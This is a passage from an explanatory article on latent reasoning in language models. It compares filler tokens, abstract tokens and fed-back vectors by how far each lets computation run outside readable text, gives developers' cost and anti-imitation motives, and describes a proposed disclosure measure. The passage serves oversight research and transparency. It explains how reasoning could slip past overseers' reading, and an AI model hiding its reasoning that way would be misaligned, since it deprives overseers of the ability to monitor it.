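| 100 abstract tokens | 6,060 | 6,060 |
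| 100 fed-back vectors | 6,060 | 6,060 |

Filler and written reasoning have the same value in the last column, although only written reasoning can build a long chain. Abstract tokens and fed-back vectors can also build a long chain, but like filler, they can't be read. A model that reasons this way would no longer have to write down the steps of a long task, which removes the basis of Emmons and colleagues' argument.

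The figure for abstract tokens assumes that nobody can decode them. That may be too pessimistic, because the model draws on a fixed vocabulary and uses some tokens much more often than others, in roughly the same pattern as words in natural language. An overseer might learn to read them as one would a foreign language. Fed-back vectors have no words to learn, so an overseer would have to rely on interpretability tools throughout.

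### Why developers might train for it

Cost is the main incentive to use filler tokens. A model writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each one. When the model reads existing text, the hardware can process many tokens per fetch. Calculation speed therefore mostly limits reading, while memory speed mostly limits writing, and Baherwani and colleagues note that chips are improving faster at calculation than at memory access.

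Supplying 300 filler tokens in a prompt costs much less than having a model write 300 tokens, but the gain is only a few points of accuracy, so companies have little incentive to use filler. They have more reason to use abstract tokens, which could replace most of the written reasoning without reducing accuracy. Abstract tokens would also make answers faster and shorten the responses a model must produce during reinforcement learning. How much a company would save depends on details such as how many requests it processes together.

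Developers may also want to protect their models from imitation. Competitors can train their own models on another model's written reasoning, but those models learn little from text that doesn't contain the computation. For example, Qwen3-235B learned only to count when trained on Opus 4.5's counting.

Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers which design it uses, so Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Their proposed measure is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. In the 60-layer model, 100 filler tokens raise it by 4%, while 100 fed-back vectors would raise it roughly a hundredfold. The measure would immediately show a switch to latent reasoning but would barely change with filler, so companies would have to test their models with and without filler and report its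 effect separately.
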